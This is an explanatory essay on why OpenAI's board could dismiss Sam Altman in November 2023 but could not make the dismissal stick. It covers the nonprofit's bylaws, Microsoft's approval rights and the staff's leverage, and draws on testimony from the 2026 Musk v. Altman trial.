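# Why OpenAI's board could fire Sam Altman in November 2023 but could not make the firing last

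## What happened at OpenAI between 17 and 22 November 2023?

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. In November 2023 it was a business controlled by a charity, and the charity's board of directors chose the chief executive. At noon on Friday 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Late on Tuesday 21 November it agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him gave up their seats.

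The directors themselves reversed their dismissal of Altman less than four and a half days after they fired him, while they still held all their original legal powers. No court set the dismissal aside, and a nonprofit corporation has no shareholders to vote it down.

*Formal authority* is the power to make decisions that are valid under the law and an organisation's governing documents. *Leverage* is the ability to make another party's decision too damaging to keep, with or without the right to overrule it. The board had formal authority over who ran OpenAI. Once it had dismissed Altman, he had no formal authority over that question, and neither did the staff or Microsoft, the largest investor, but all three had a great deal of leverage.

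Much of the detail became public only through *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit that went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and later started a competitor, accused Altman and others of using a charity for private profit.

### How a charity came to control a business

Altman, Musk, the engineer Greg Brockman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and several others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. Its stated mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, benefits all of humanity. By 2017 the founders had concluded that they would "need a big computer", as Sutskever put it at the trial, and therefore far more money. According to Sutskever's account, reported by Piedmont Exedra (2026), the founders discussed for-profit structures, Musk insisted on control and most of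 the economic interest, and he left the board in early 2018 when they could not agree.

In March 2019, those who stayed settled on a hybrid that OpenAI (2019) called a "capped-profit" company. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of their investment, and any return above that went to the nonprofit. For the first investors the multiple was 100, so a stake of $10 million could return at most $1 billion. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told colleagues in a July 2019 email that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies" and that she doubted it constrained anyone much. Her email is among the more than 200 documents that GeekWire, a technology news site, reviewed when exhibits from the lawsuit came out in January 2026.

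Control of OpenAI was separate from the cap, which dealt with money. According to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, the nonprofit (legally OpenAI, Inc.) wholly owned a small company, OpenAI GP LLC, which controlled the business. Investors and employees had a claim on profits but no vote on who ran the business. They also signed agreements that the company's duty to the OpenAI Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". In the Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, OpenAI said its duty is to humanity. The nonprofit was renamed the OpenAI Foundation in October 2025, as its chair, Bret Taylor, announced in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025).

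Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, agreed in 2021 to put in up to $2 billion more, and added $10 billion in January 2023. It had no seat on the board.

Employees had money at stake too. OpenAI gave its staff *profit participation units* rather than the shares or options common at technology companies. As Sherwood News explained, these units are claims on the company's future profits. OpenAI was not listed on a stock market, so employees who wanted cash before those profits arrived needed a buyer. That usually meant a *tender offer*, an arranged sale in which outside investors buy units from employees at a set price. Victor and Woo's *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up* described an earlier tender offer that let some staff cash out. Another, led by the venture firm Thrive Capital at a price that reportedly valued OpenAI at $86 billion, was still pending when the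 board dismissed Altman.

### The people

The nonprofit's board had six members that November. Three others (Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd) had left earlier in the year and nobody had replaced them, so four votes made a majority.

Three of the six directors worked at OpenAI. Altman was chief executive, Brockman was president and chaired the board, and Sutskever was chief scientist. The board relied partly on a long memo Sutskever had written about Altman's conduct. The other three were the *independent directors*, who did not work at OpenAI and held no equity in it. Adam D'Angelo ran Quora, a question-and-answer website. Helen Toner was director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, had joined in November 2018. In recorded testimony, she recalled being "cautiously optimistic" at the time about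 an organisation that she believed had been "structured to resist pressure from investors" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

Three people outside the board are important to these events. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, had joined in 2018 after working on AI products at Tesla and Leap Motion, and had led the development of ChatGPT. Emmett Shear had co-founded Twitch, a video-streaming service that Amazon bought in 2014 for nearly $1 billion. Murati and Shear each served as interim chief executive that week, for about two days by the dates in *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Satya Nadella was and still is the chief executive of Microsoft.

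### From Thursday evening to Tuesday night

Times below are Pacific, the time at OpenAI's offices. Most of the clock times come from the exhibits that GeekWire examined.

- Thursday 16 November, evening: The four directors who were about to remove Altman told Murati that she would be interim chief executive. She had less than 24 hours to prepare.
- Friday 17 November, shortly before noon: Murati telephoned Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, to warn them. Altman himself heard 10 to 15 minutes later. The board had not consulted Microsoft.
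- Friday, noon: The board told Altman on a video call that it had dismissed him. Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner had voted for it, four to none. In the public statement, OpenAI (2023) gave as the reason that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors added that Brockman would give up the chair and stay on as an employee.
- Friday, afternoon and evening: Sutskever defended the decision at a staff meeting, which began at 2 p.m. Brockman resigned within hours, and so did Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, along with a handful of other researchers.
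- Saturday 18 November, morning: Nadella texted Altman at 7:42 to ask whether he was free to talk. Altman replied that he was on a board call. Nadella told him to ring afterwards: "I have one idea."
- Saturday, evening: At 8:25 Nadella passed on a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. Microsoft had drawn up papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and could file them on Monday morning.
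- Saturday or Sunday: The directors held a call with the leaders of Anthropic, a rival AI company that former OpenAI staff had founded, about merging the two. Sutskever, who opposed the idea, recalled that the talks ended almost at once.
- Sunday 19 November: Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate. The board named Shear interim chief executive in Murati's place and did not reinstate Altman. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was prepared to hire Altman and key members of his team.
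- Monday 20 November: Nearly all of OpenAI's staff, 745 of about 770 by the usual count, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Sutskever signed it. By 7:45 a.m. his public regret was already in the news, in Hetzner and Ivanova (2023), in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*.
- Tuesday 21 November, daytime: Shear talked with the remaining directors while Altman, Nadella, Scott and Smith traded texts about who should sit on a new board. Altman proposed Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, the economist Larry Summers, and D'Angelo.
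- Tuesday, late evening: OpenAI announced that Altman would return with that board.
- Wednesday 29 November: Altman formally took up the post again, as Metz (2023), in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO*, reported. The messages that Altman and Taylor sent to staff that day confirmed that Murati would go back to being chief technology officer and that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board.

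Accounts differ on whether Altman returned on 21 or 22 November only because they use different time zones. *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (Gordon, 2023) appeared at 1:51 a.m. on Wednesday in New York, which was 10:51 p.m. on Tuesday in San Francisco.

Altman was on a call with the board less than 20 hours after it had dismissed him, and by the end of Saturday the press was reporting that the directors were discussing his return. Microsoft's public offer and the employees' letter came later, so they cannot explain why the board began to negotiate, though they may well explain how the negotiation ended. Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a place for the staff to go about a day and a half before the staff threatened to go there.

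### Where the evidence comes from

The first accounts came from reporters working fast, mostly with unnamed sources, and some of the people who gave them information favored one side of the dispute. The New Yorker later reported that Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb and an ally of Altman's, had sent a journalist unflattering information about the board.

Later books and longer investigations drew on more interviews and documents, but readers still had to take much of them on trust. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who published a biography of Altman in 2025, wrote in the newspaper that Sutskever had expected OpenAI's employees to cheer the firing. When a lawyer asked him about that sentence under oath, Sutskever said he had expected them not to feel strongly either way. The correction is modest, since he misjudged the staff on either account, but Hagey had described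 his expectations without speaking to him for the article.

The most substantial magazine account is a 16,000-word article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz in The New Yorker of April 2026, which they discussed with the Lawfare editor Kate Klonick in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (2026). They drew on memos by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). The New Yorker put Sutskever's dossier on Altman at about 70 pages, but Sutskever himself put it at 52, a figure repeated in The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He had written a separate memo about Brockman, which may account for the difference.

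Sutskever gave his figure on 1 October 2025 in a deposition, a session of sworn answers to lawyers before a trial, according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure*. The transcript, since made public, is the closest thing to an insider's account from the board's side, but Sutskever was recalling events from two years earlier. He often answered that he did not remember, sometimes on basic points such as which director had asked him for the memo.

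The January 2026 exhibits are better for the sequence of events because people wrote those texts and emails as the events happened. But GeekWire described them as a partial record chosen to support Musk's claims, so messages that helped OpenAI's case were less likely to be included. Redactions also hide the names of the people Microsoft's executives rejected for the new board.

At the trial, the jury watched recorded testimony from Murati on 6 May 2026 (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026) and from McCauley the next day. It also heard from Toner, whom Fortune (2026) quoted as saying that there was "no one single cause" for the firing. Nadella and Sutskever appeared in person on 11 May and Altman on 12 May.

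Most of these witnesses had something to lose. Altman and Microsoft were defendants, and Nadella told the jury that he had wanted to protect Microsoft's investment. Toner and McCauley were defending a decision that had led to the loss of their board seats. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reports that Sutskever put his remaining stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion. He had also said in his deposition that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. He was therefore speaking against his own financial interest when he accused Altman of lying, which is a reason to take the accusation seriously. His claims that he changed sides to save the company and had not been worried about his equity deserve less weight because they flatter him, though they may still be true.

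The parties disagreed about which event was a coup. McCauley testified that the board had heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and describing the firing as "an evil coup". Musk's lawyers called Altman's return a coup plotted by Microsoft. According to California Insider, Altman said he went back at the board's invitation.

The verdict did not settle any of this. On 18 May 2026 the jury took two hours to reject Musk's claims because he had sued too late. It did not rule on their merits (Fortune, 2026), so it never had to choose between Altman's account and those of four former colleagues. Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had testified under oath that he lied to, misled or deceived them. Altman, also under oath, attributed the firing to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

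## What could the board lawfully do, and what lay outside its power?

The board's power to dismiss Altman came from the nonprofit's bylaws, its rules for governing itself. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which it filed with California as a charity, includes the bylaws from January 2016. The directors must have amended them later, because the 2016 text allows at most seven directors and the board had nine at the start of 2023. But the rule for dismissing a chief executive seems to have survived. David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified as an expert for Musk, found that a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive until October 2025, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026).

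### Four votes out of six

A Delaware nonprofit has no shareholders, but it may have *members*, who elect the directors. Under OpenAI's bylaws, the directors were the only members, so they elected one another and nobody else had a vote. The legal scholars Fried and Reiter call people in this position "agents without principals" in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (2026).

The directors followed different procedures when acting as members than when acting as a board. As members, they could remove any director, with or without cause. A majority could do this by signing a written consent, without a meeting or advance notice to the others. As a board, they could remove any officer, including the chief executive, with or without cause. Officers served "at the pleasure of the Board", though an employment contract might have given a removed officer a claim to compensation. But a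 board meeting required 48 hours' notice to every director, and the board could act without a meeting only if every director agreed in writing.

These procedures help explain how the directors could act without their chair's knowledge. *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* (Confino, 2023) reported that Brockman, the chair, did not know about the meeting to fire Altman. An ordinary board meeting would have required two days' notice to both men. To avoid this, four of the six members could sign a written consent removing Altman and Brockman as directors. These four would then be the entire board and could dismiss Altman as chief executive by unanimous written consent. This is a reconstruction from the 2016 text, and the directors may have proceeded differently.

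Officers who believe a board removed them improperly can ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to decide who holds the post, under section 225 of the state's corporation statute. Vice Chancellor Will (2025) handled such a dispute at Altumind, where three of five directors had tried to remove the other two as officers. Altman did not bring such a case. Witnesses at the 2026 trial accused the board of following bad legal advice, but the experts quoted in *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026) thought poor governance was the more likely explanation.

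On the morning of 17 November, the three independent directors, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, were one vote short of a majority and could not act without Sutskever. Removing Altman and Brockman cut the board to four. Three directors were now enough for both a majority and a quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid meeting, so the independent directors could act alone. They therefore no longer needed Sutskever's vote when he withdrew his support by signing the employee letter on Monday.

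Reversing the dismissal also became harder than keeping it, because a tied vote would have left Altman dismissed. With all four directors present, a motion to reappoint him needed three votes, so at least two of the independent directors had to support it.

Nobody could force the three out, either. Only the members could elect directors, change the number of seats or amend the bylaws. The staff could demand that the board resign, but directors who refused would have stayed in office at least until the next annual election, when they and Sutskever would have been the only voters. Altman's allies could propose names for a new board, but the old board still had to elect it.

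### From the charity down to the company

In 2019, the nonprofit moved all of its employees into the new for-profit business, as Fried and Reiter recount. Its board therefore governed the people who built ChatGPT indirectly, through OpenAI GP LLC.

The nonprofit's control did not depend on how much of the business it owned. Microsoft held 49% of the operating company, other investors and employees another 49%, and the nonprofit 2%, according to figures repeated in *Exclusive-OpenAI investors considering suing the board after CEO’s abrupt firing* (Tong, Hu and Godoy, Reuters). Yet the nonprofit had full governance rights over the holding company in which employees and investors had their stakes, according to a late 2022 map of the corporate structure that Fortune (2023) reviewed.

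Under OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), OpenAI GP managed Aestas, a holding company in the group. It decided whether a tender offer could go ahead, how many units people could sell, at what price, and who could take part. So the board had formal authority, through OpenAI GP, over the employees' share sale as well as over who ran the company.

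On the signature page, Altman signed for OpenAI GP as its chief executive. The board's instructions would normally have reached the business through him, which is one reason the board needed an interim chief executive as soon as it dismissed him.

Fried and Reiter found only one earlier company where a self-appointed board with a social mission could override investors, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Its independent directors had authority over the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand, while the owner, Unilever, controlled operations and finance. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, controlled the whole business.

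### Whom the directors had to serve

Directors of a Delaware nonprofit owe it a duty of care, which broadly means making informed and diligent decisions, and a duty of loyalty, which means putting its interests ahead of their own. The California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), an agreement that set conditions for OpenAI's restructuring that year, lists the nonprofit, its mission and the public it is meant to benefit as the beneficiaries of these duties, but not investors or employees. Fried and Reiter likewise found no fiduciary duty that would have barred the directors from harming investors in pursuit of the mission.

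The nonprofit's mission is legally set out in its certificate of incorporation, the document that creates a corporation. The original certificate, from December 2015, gave the purpose as funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology that would benefit the public. It also ruled out organizing the nonprofit for anyone's private gain. By 2025 the wording was "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", as quoted in *An Open Letter* by Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring.

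Members of the public cannot easily take a charity's directors to court, so enforcement falls mainly to state attorneys general. Delaware's attorney general had jurisdiction over OpenAI because the nonprofit incorporated there, and California's did because it operated there. In *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, the nonprofit law scholars Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz argue that some government authority has to stay alert in such a case, or the for-profit companies may put their own interests ahead of the charity's purpose.

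The directors and executives argued about these duties during the crisis. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, accused the board of violating its fiduciary duties and told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One director answered that the destruction of the company "could be consistent with the board's mission". Fried and Reiter take the exchange from The New York Times.

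The documents supported the director's position more strongly, because the board's duty was to the mission and the company was a means to it. But the company was also the charity's main asset and nearly its only way of influencing how anyone built AGI. Directors who let it collapse would have needed good reason to think the mission would be better served without it, and Kwon could fairly have asked what that reason was.

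### What the OpenAI Charter added

OpenAI published its Charter before it had any investors. In it, OpenAI declared that its "primary fiduciary duty" is to humanity. It also committed to using any influence it gains over AGI for everyone's benefit, and to avoiding uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". OpenAI expected to need a great deal of money, and it promised to minimize conflicts of interest among employees and other stakeholders that could hinder broad benefit.

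OpenAI's Charter promised that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. The details would be worked out in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance" of success within two years, according to the copy of the Charter in AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents.

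This clause makes the board's weekend call with Anthropic look less eccentric, since OpenAI had said publicly that it might one day help a rival. But the commitment applied only when a rival was close to building AGI, so it did not authorize a merger.

The Charter's legal force came indirectly, from the contracts that investors and employees had accepted. It was not part of the certificate of incorporation, and "humanity" cannot sue a board for breach of duty. Not For Private Gain points out that the for-profit company's operating agreement put the Charter ahead of profit. An investor who had accepted those terms could hardly call it a breach if the board gave up revenue for the sake of the Charter. But the agreement gave outsiders no right to make the board follow the Charter.

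The 2025 California agreement similarly treats the Charter as a description of the principles for carrying out the mission, and requires the company to publish it. OpenAI's new principles of April 2026 omit the promise to assist a rival, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.

### What investors had agreed to

In a large purple box at the front of its investment paperwork, OpenAI warned investors that they could lose everything they put in and "not see any return". It added that they would be wise to think of the investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it was hard to know what role money would play in a world with AGI. The Aestas agreement of April 2023 opens with a similar warning that the company might never make a profit, had no obligation to make one, and could put all of its cash flow back into research without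 owing its members anything.

On Monday 20 November, Mathews (2023) reported in *OpenAI’s venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table* that several venture capital firms were considering suing the board, though it was unclear what they would allege. OpenAI's backers included Khosla Ventures, Tiger Global, Thrive Capital, Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz. Most of them had bought in that April through a $300 million tender offer that valued OpenAI at $29 billion. Their purchase entitled them to a share of profits but gave them no control. That share might be worth nothing if Altman and the staff went to Microsoft.

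The investors had a real grievance but little legal recourse. Venture capitalists normally have board seats or votes in the companies they finance, but these investors had neither. Minor Myers, a law professor at the University of Connecticut, told Tong and colleagues, "There is nobody exactly who is in the seat of an injured investor." Paul Weitzel, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, told them that investors who found a way to sue would still have a "weak case". Companies have wide latitude in business decisions, including ones that go badly, and Weitzel pointed out that Apple had once fired Steve Jobs. OpenAI's use of a limited liability company to run the business may have protected the directors further, because that structure can narrow their duties to investors.

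The investors' best argument would probably have been that the directors were careless, because they had put a company worth tens of billions of dollars at risk with little preparation. But the directors owed their duty of care to the nonprofit, so even if a court had found them careless, the claim would naturally have belonged to the nonprofit or to an attorney general acting for the public. Altman's return the next day removed the immediate threat to the investors' money.

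### What Microsoft could veto

Microsoft knew that a nonprofit controlled the company it had invested in, and had even used this as a selling point. On 10 November 2023, a week before the firing, Microsoft's Brad Smith asked a conference in Paris whether people would have more confidence in technology from a nonprofit or from a company "entirely controlled by one human being". The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* described the remark as a dig at Mark Zuckerberg's Meta.

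Microsoft did have some contractual protection. GeekWire found the terms in an internal OpenAI memo dated June 2019, a month before the two companies announced Microsoft's first investment. A majority of the limited partners, the investors who supply capital but do not manage the business, had to approve "Major Decisions". These included changes to the company's structure, distributions (payments to the partners), and any merger or dissolution. Votes were weighted by how much each partner had contributed, and Microsoft had contributed 85% of the total, so no Major Decision could pass without its consent.

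Dismissing the chief executive is not among the decisions that GeekWire listed. GeekWire did not print the whole memo, so its list may be incomplete, but other evidence also suggests that Microsoft had no right to approve the dismissal. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive who worked on the investment side of the relationship, testified that the company had "Zero voting rights". After the firing, Nadella complained that "surprises are bad" and called for changes to OpenAI's governance, as Confino reported. If Microsoft had held an approval right, invoking it would have been the obvious first step.

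The same terms did restrict what the board could do next. A merger with Anthropic would have been a Major Decision if it involved the capped-profit company. So would formally dissolving the company, even if the mission might have justified it. Microsoft's approval rights evidently lasted, since Wetter testified that they also covered the later conversion into a public benefit corporation. The directors could therefore remove Altman on their own, but they would have needed Microsoft's consent for the most drastic alternatives to taking him back.

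### What the documents could not supply

The board could appoint a chief executive, but OpenAI's employees were free to resign rather than work for that person. California law also voids most agreements that bar people from joining a competitor.

The Aestas agreement could make leaving expensive. The company could require departing employees to withdraw from the holding company, and they then lost any units they had not yet earned through length of service. They also lost the rest unless they signed a release of legal claims within 60 days. This could be a strong reason to stay while the units were valuable, but a much weaker one if the company seemed about to collapse or another employer offered to make up the loss.

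The board also had limited control over money. OpenAI GP could approve a tender offer and set its terms, but the board could not make Thrive Capital go through with the purchase. Confino noted that investors might also withdraw future funding, depending on the terms of their original deals. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to its technology. The board could not stop customers from taking their business elsewhere.

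Most of the company's value therefore depended on people the board could not command. As Myers observed during the crisis, this gave OpenAI's employees more leverage over the board than its venture capital investors had.

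## Why did the board fire Altman, and how did its method weaken its position?

The directors could not order OpenAI's staff to stay after Altman left, so they had to persuade employees that firing him was right. Several of the people who built the case against him have since described it under oath, but in November 2023 the directors withheld nearly all of it from the staff, Microsoft and the public.

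### Sutskever's memo

That autumn, Sutskever sent the three independent directors a 52-page memo that opened by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and pitting them against one another. Sutskever had already told the directors this in conversation, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, had asked him for screenshots as evidence. In his deposition, Sutskever said he had thought the right response was "termination". *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that he confirmed in court in May 2026 that he had written the memo, which also blamed Altman's conduct for a loss of trust and productivity.

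Sutskever built the memo out of many small incidents. In one, Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would operate. In another, Dario Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and to have Brockman fired, and Altman had neither accepted nor rejected those conditions. Farrow and Marantz, who reviewed the memos for The New Yorker, found no single piece of conclusive evidence in them. Such a case can still be sound, because a habit of deception may become visible only across many incidents. But it is hard to explain in a sentence or two to several hundred anxious employees.

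Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. She had made similar complaints to Altman more than a year earlier, in a document dated 30 September 2022. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field) quotes her as writing that "constant panic" around projects and people was causing "chaos and churn". Murati testified at the trial that Altman would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another, Khaleej Times reported. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been honest with her by the fall of 2023, she answered "Not always", according to *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). The public did not hear about her part in the firing until March 2024, when New York Times reporter Mike Isaac (2024) posted that she had taken concerns about Altman to the board in the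 weeks before it.

Sutskever relied heavily on Murati and checked little of what she told him. He wrote that Y Combinator, the startup investor that Altman once ran, had pushed Altman out for similar behavior. Murati had told him this after hearing it from Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He also relied on Murati's word when he wrote that the payments company Stripe had "essentially" fired Brockman. Asked why he had not checked with Brockman, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He told the lawyers that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

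So where the memo agrees with Murati's testimony, the two often amount to one witness.

### What the directors had seen for themselves

The independent directors had their own reasons to distrust Altman. McCauley testified that they had "buckets of concerns" and "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to The Mendocino Voice. In her deposition, which Heath excerpts in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, she agreed that six matters had contributed to the firing. Three involved a safety panel, separate from the board, that was supposed to review new models before release.

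- Altman did not tell the board before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022.
- He assured the board that the safety panel had approved three additions to GPT-4, the model OpenAI was then preparing. According to Farrow and Marantz, Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial ones, which let users adapt the model to particular tasks or run it as a personal assistant.
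- He did not mention that a test of GPT-4 had gone ahead in India without the panel's review. McCauley heard about it from an employee as she was leaving a board meeting.
- He told Murati that OpenAI's legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, did not need the panel's review.
- He dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board.
- He claimed that McCauley had said Toner should obviously leave the board. McCauley called this a misrepresentation.

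Toner testified that she found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, according to the trial notes of Robertson, Lopatto and Field. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* gives a slightly different version, in which she first heard of the release because an OpenAI employee asked another director whether the board knew about it. In both accounts, Altman had not told her. Zilis, who was still a director then, said that the "entire board" had voiced extreme concern, which cannot be literally true because Altman and Brockman were on the board.

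OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free research preview and few people foresaw its success, so Altman may not have thought the board needed to know about it. But Toner said she was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little. She concluded that Altman had no interest in helping the directors oversee him.

The GPT-4 Turbo accusation has the best evidence. Murati testified that what Altman told her was not true. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* reported that she had checked with Jason Kwon, who headed the legal department, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". The New Yorker also quotes a message in which Kwon told her he was "confused where sam got that impression". An honest misunderstanding is still possible, and Murati herself described a "misalignment" between the two men. An OpenAI representative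 told the magazine that the matter was "not a big deal".

Murati also testified that she made sure the model went through the safety panel anyway. Her testimony undercuts the account that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, gave Schizer, his expert on nonprofit governance, in which Altman released the model without a review. Schizer, assuming Molo's facts were right, said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Sutskever conceded that when he wrote the memo he had not known whether Altman supported or opposed a review. He said, "back then, I thought I knew it."

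Toner described another grievance, about money. After people at a dinner asked D'Angelo about OpenAI's startup fund, which invested in other companies, he emailed the board to find out how it worked. The directors then learned that Altman owned the fund. Altman was supposed to be a director with no financial interest in OpenAI, and Toner said he had not disclosed his stake.

Altman denies being dishonest. He told the jury that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". When Molo asked whether he was completely trustworthy, he replied, "I believe so", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He told Farrow and Marantz that the criticism came from his tendency, especially early in his career, to be "too much of a conflict avoider".

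That explanation fits some of the evidence well, since a manager who hates conflict may tell two rivals what each wants to hear, and both may later call it lying. It fits the GPT-4 approvals less well, because the directors wanted a fact from him about what the safety panel had done, though he may have been misinformed. But six such matters in about a year, along with complaints from two of his most senior colleagues, gave the directors fair grounds to doubt him, even if some of the accusations were wrong.

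### How much of it was about safety

The directors were troubled that they could not rely on Altman's account of how OpenAI handled safety, though none of these witnesses identified a model that was too dangerous to release. The directors expected this problem to matter more as the technology improved. McCauley testified that the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". Farrow and Marantz report that Sutskever told another director he did not think Altman was the person to "have his finger on the button".

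McCauley was worried partly about the structure. The board oversaw a business but did not see its daily work, and had few ways to learn about it except through the chief executive. She testified that Altman was not forthcoming enough for this arrangement to work, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

Murati, by contrast, said her own concerns were "completely management related". During the weekend of the firing, the company also told employees that the decision had nothing to do with "malfeasance" or its safety practices, and attributed it to a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board. *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps* (MacLellan, 2023) quoted the statement that Monday. The statement was accurate in that no unsafe product had prompted the firing, but it left out why the directors cared so much about candor and made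 their reason for acting sound fairly minor to employees.

The testimony does not support the popular theory that the directors fired Altman to stop a frightening technical advance. People drew that theory from a Reuters report of 22 November, which said that OpenAI researchers had written to the board about a powerful discovery and connected it with a project called Q* (pronounced "Q star"). Q* is not among the six matters that McCauley confirmed, and Toner rejected the idea that a technical advance had scared the board on a podcast in May 2024. She blamed Altman for withholding information, misrepresenting events and "in some cases outright lying to the board", as Fortune (2024) reported.

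### Why it happened in November

Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. He would not call this planning, because for most of that time he did not believe Altman could be removed. He testified that he was waiting until the majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

At the start of 2023 the board had nine members, so removing Altman would have taken five votes. Then three directors left. Hoffman had co-founded a competitor, Inflection, which had made Sutskever feel "betrayed", though Altman still thought Hoffman was "generally a good board member". Zilis had close ties to Musk. Hurd left to run for president. With six members remaining, a majority was four, and Sutskever and the three independent directors together had four votes.

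The vacancies stayed open because the directors could not agree on whom to add. The board had considered the AI safety researchers Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra. Toner testified that Altman generally proposed people from commercial startups instead and contributed significantly to the deadlock. She also said that he had wanted to donate several hundred thousand dollars to Hurd's campaign while expecting Hurd to return to the board. He dropped the idea after the three independent directors objected.

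If Altman was stalling on appointing new directors, the delay hurt him, because two more directors loyal to him would have raised the majority needed to fire him to five, and he had only four opponents.

Altman had also tried to remove one of those opponents, D'Angelo. According to Toner, Altman emailed the board in April 2023 to say that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large, because D'Angelo's company, Quora, sold a chatbot product called Poe. Toner objected that Poe ran on other companies' models, including OpenAI's, and that the board had agreed that only training rival models would disqualify a director. Brockman then gave a different reason, that D'Angelo was confusing people inside the company by being both a customer and a director. Toner thought the two men were looking for an excuse to remove D'Angelo because he had become a more active director. This is her interpretation,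 and D'Angelo did have a business interest in AI models.

In October 2023 Toner herself became the target, after publishing a paper that praised Anthropic and implicitly criticized OpenAI. Sutskever thought publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. He discussed her departure with Altman and, at least at one point, supported it.

The quarrel over McCauley's opinion mattered because Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had three votes against Toner and needed a fourth. If McCauley also wanted Toner out, they had it. McCauley testified that Altman had misreported her view to another director, an accusation the directors could check by talking to each other.

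The timing can be explained without Toner's motives, though she had an obvious personal interest in what happened next. All four directors needed one another's votes, and each month the board might gain a member or lose one of the four.

### Secrecy, and what it cost

Sutskever sent his memo only to the independent directors. He testified that if Altman had learned of their discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear." The fear was reasonable, because Altman needed to win over only one of the four directors opposing him to keep his job. They also could not easily bring in Brockman, the chair of the board, because Sutskever had written a second memo criticizing him. Evan Epstein, a specialist in corporate governance at UC Law San Francisco, was astonished that the chair did not know about the meetings ("how are these meetings taking place?"), but telling Brockman would probably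 have meant telling Altman.

As a result, the directors could not investigate properly. In the memo, Sutskever suggested that they talk to several colleagues, including the research executive Bob McGrew. He did not know whether they had, and he recalled no discussion of it. He himself had not spoken to Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo. Wider inquiries might have strengthened the case or removed its weaker parts. The directors would also have learned beforehand how the staff felt about Altman.

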